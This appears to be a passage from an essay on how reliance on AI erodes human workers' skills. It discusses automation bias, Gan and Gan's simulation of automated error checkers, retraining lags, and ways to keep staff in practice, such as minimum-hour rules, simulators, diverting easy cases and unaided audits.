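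Bauer thinks *κ* is close to zero and estimates that radiologists would have to work through 92% of cases to keep their skill. The evidence is a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which found that wrong AI suggestions misled readers during the task (automation bias). It didn't measure what the readers learned, so it is weak evidence about *κ*. An analyst who works out an answer before seeing the AI's probably learns a good deal from a routine case, while one who glances at the AI's answer and approves it probably learns almost nothing. The way people review may therefore matter more than the number of cases they review.

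The formula also applies to a single worker who keeps their job however few cases the AI hands them. In the call center example, the 60 remaining workers got more practice on hard calls because the center had cut its staff. The paradox is a bigger problem for a company that keeps many people on standby.

### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan model an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Human skill improves detection even while the checker works, but the better the checker, the less that skill adds. The organization therefore knowingly reduces practice and training, even though it bears all the losses from the errors it misses.

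The figures below come from a simulation. They are outputs of the model, and nobody has measured them in a real organization.

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

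When the best checker fails, the staff who used it are not much better at catching errors than people with no special training, who would catch about 13%. They recover because the organization starts to retrain them immediately. How long that takes depends on the length of a period, which the model does not define.

The organization with the best checker hasn't made a mistake by its own standards. Over a long run of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the least informative checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% and the other organization misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error during a failure would do and who would suffer it. When an organization with the intermediate checker bears only 30% of the harm, its detection rate at the start of a failure falls from 50% to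 23%.

The mechanism applies most directly to staff who see the AI's output on the cases they review. Singh and colleagues' model is a better fit for cases in an automated band. Nobody looks at those cases, so human skill adds nothing there until the AI fails.

#### When retraining arrives too late

Retraining people after the AI fails doesn't help with the cases that arrive before the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, the organization needs a skill level of 1 to meet its detection target, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to work. A team that starts at 1 meets the target at first, but its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over the next three periods. To stay at 1 or above until the training takes effect, the team has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37.

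With a lag of eight periods, the starting level would have to be 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.1. The organization needs a smaller reserve if qualified people are already due to arrive, or if doing the work by hand during the failure keeps everyone in practice.

#### Accepting more false alarms

The organization can also catch more errors during a failure by telling staff to flag anything slightly doubtful. In the simulation, when the best checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors if they flag 5% of correct cases, and 50.6% if they flag 20%.

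Suppose 1,000 cases arrive during the failure and 20 contain errors. The stricter rule catches about six more errors but also produces 147 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra error caught. This is reasonable if the organization can hold the flagged cases until the checker is working again, but a poor choice if an already overloaded team has to investigate each one at length.

### Ways to keep people in practice

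Some regulators require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed US reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days.

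The reactor rule requires 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11% of a full-time job. If the call center required that much practice on calls the AI normally takes, the practice would take up the equivalent of six or seven of its 60 workers. Some of that time would still be useful to the center, because the workers would be answering real calls.

A minimum number of hours or landings is easy to enforce, but it doesn't measure skill, and a pilot can make three landings while the automation does most of the flying in between. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often they did. Reactor operators have to pass an operating test every year in addition to meeting a minimum, and the test is better evidence that they can still do the job.

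Simulation lets people practice handling failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. For a call center or a moderation team, a simulator could be as simple as a set of past cases with the AI's answers removed. Because the right answers are known, the exercise also measures how well people perform.

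However, simulated work takes workers away from customers. Two hours a week for each of the call center's 60 workers would take 120 hours, or the time of four or five workers. Somebody also has to keep adding new cases, and old cases won't prepare people for a kind of fraud that nobody has seen yet.

An organization could also send people a share of the easy cases that the AI could finish. If the call center diverted 10% of the AI's 12,000 weekly calls, people would get 1,200 more calls a week. These would take 100 hours, about four workers' time, so the center could keep about ten trainees busy with easy calls instead of six. But some customers would get worse service. If the AI gives wrong answers on 3% of these calls and trainees on 8%, the center would make about 60 more mistakes a week.

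Of the three remedies, only this one directly replaces the work novices used to learn from. It can also serve as a random audit if the center chooses the cases by chance, records what the AI would have answered, and hides that answer from the trainee. An experienced colleague would then have to settle disagreements between the trainee and the AI, since many would be the trainee's mistakes.

People can also practice by working without the AI's help on cases they already handle. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off. Singh and colleagues mention hospital protocols that require doctors to handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgment before they consult it. These methods take little extra effort for a team that already reviews doubtful cases, but they don't return the easy cases to the team.

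Whatever a company chooses, it should test people without the AI, because good results with the AI can hide a decline in their own skill. Small tests will miss a gradual decline. Gan and Gan calculate that if a team catches half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate in a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, so a company would need to combine results from many people or compare tests far apart in time.

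### Is the skill worth keeping?

Practice can be a waste of money if the AI hardly ever fails. Suppose practice costs a bank $60,000 a year, and 2,000 fraudulent payments of $100 each arrive on a day when its AI is down. If practiced analysts catch 75% of them and unpracticed ones 21.5%, as in the simulation, practice saves about $107,000 that day. Practice is worth paying for if the bank expects more than about half a day of failure a year. If the bank expects only one hour, practice would save less than $5,000.

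The bank may also have a cheaper option, such as holding payments until the AI recovers or switching to a second system. Gan and Gan accept that an organization may then need little or no human reserve, and they don't argue for giving people as much of the work as possible. Some skills are also easy to relearn, so a center whose AI answers questions about office hours has no reason to make people rehearse the answers.

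But this calculation includes only failures that the bank notices. Random audits can find others, such as a new type of fraud that looks legitimate to the AI, but only if the auditors can recognize fraud without the AI's help. The bank will also learn about many stolen payments when customers eventually report them, but a moderation team won't learn this way about a threat that the AI left online and nobody reported. If the team's members can no longer judge posts for themselves, the company loses its evidence that the AI is reliable enough to work without them.

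Auditing needs far fewer people than taking over the whole service. One person spending 30 seconds on each decision can audit 600 in five hours. A company with a reliable AI and a safe way to pause its work could therefore let most of its staff's skills lapse and keep a small group of experts in regular unaided practice. But those experts will eventually leave, and their successors will need easy cases to learn on. Training takes time, so the company has to start sending trainees those cases well before the last experts leave.
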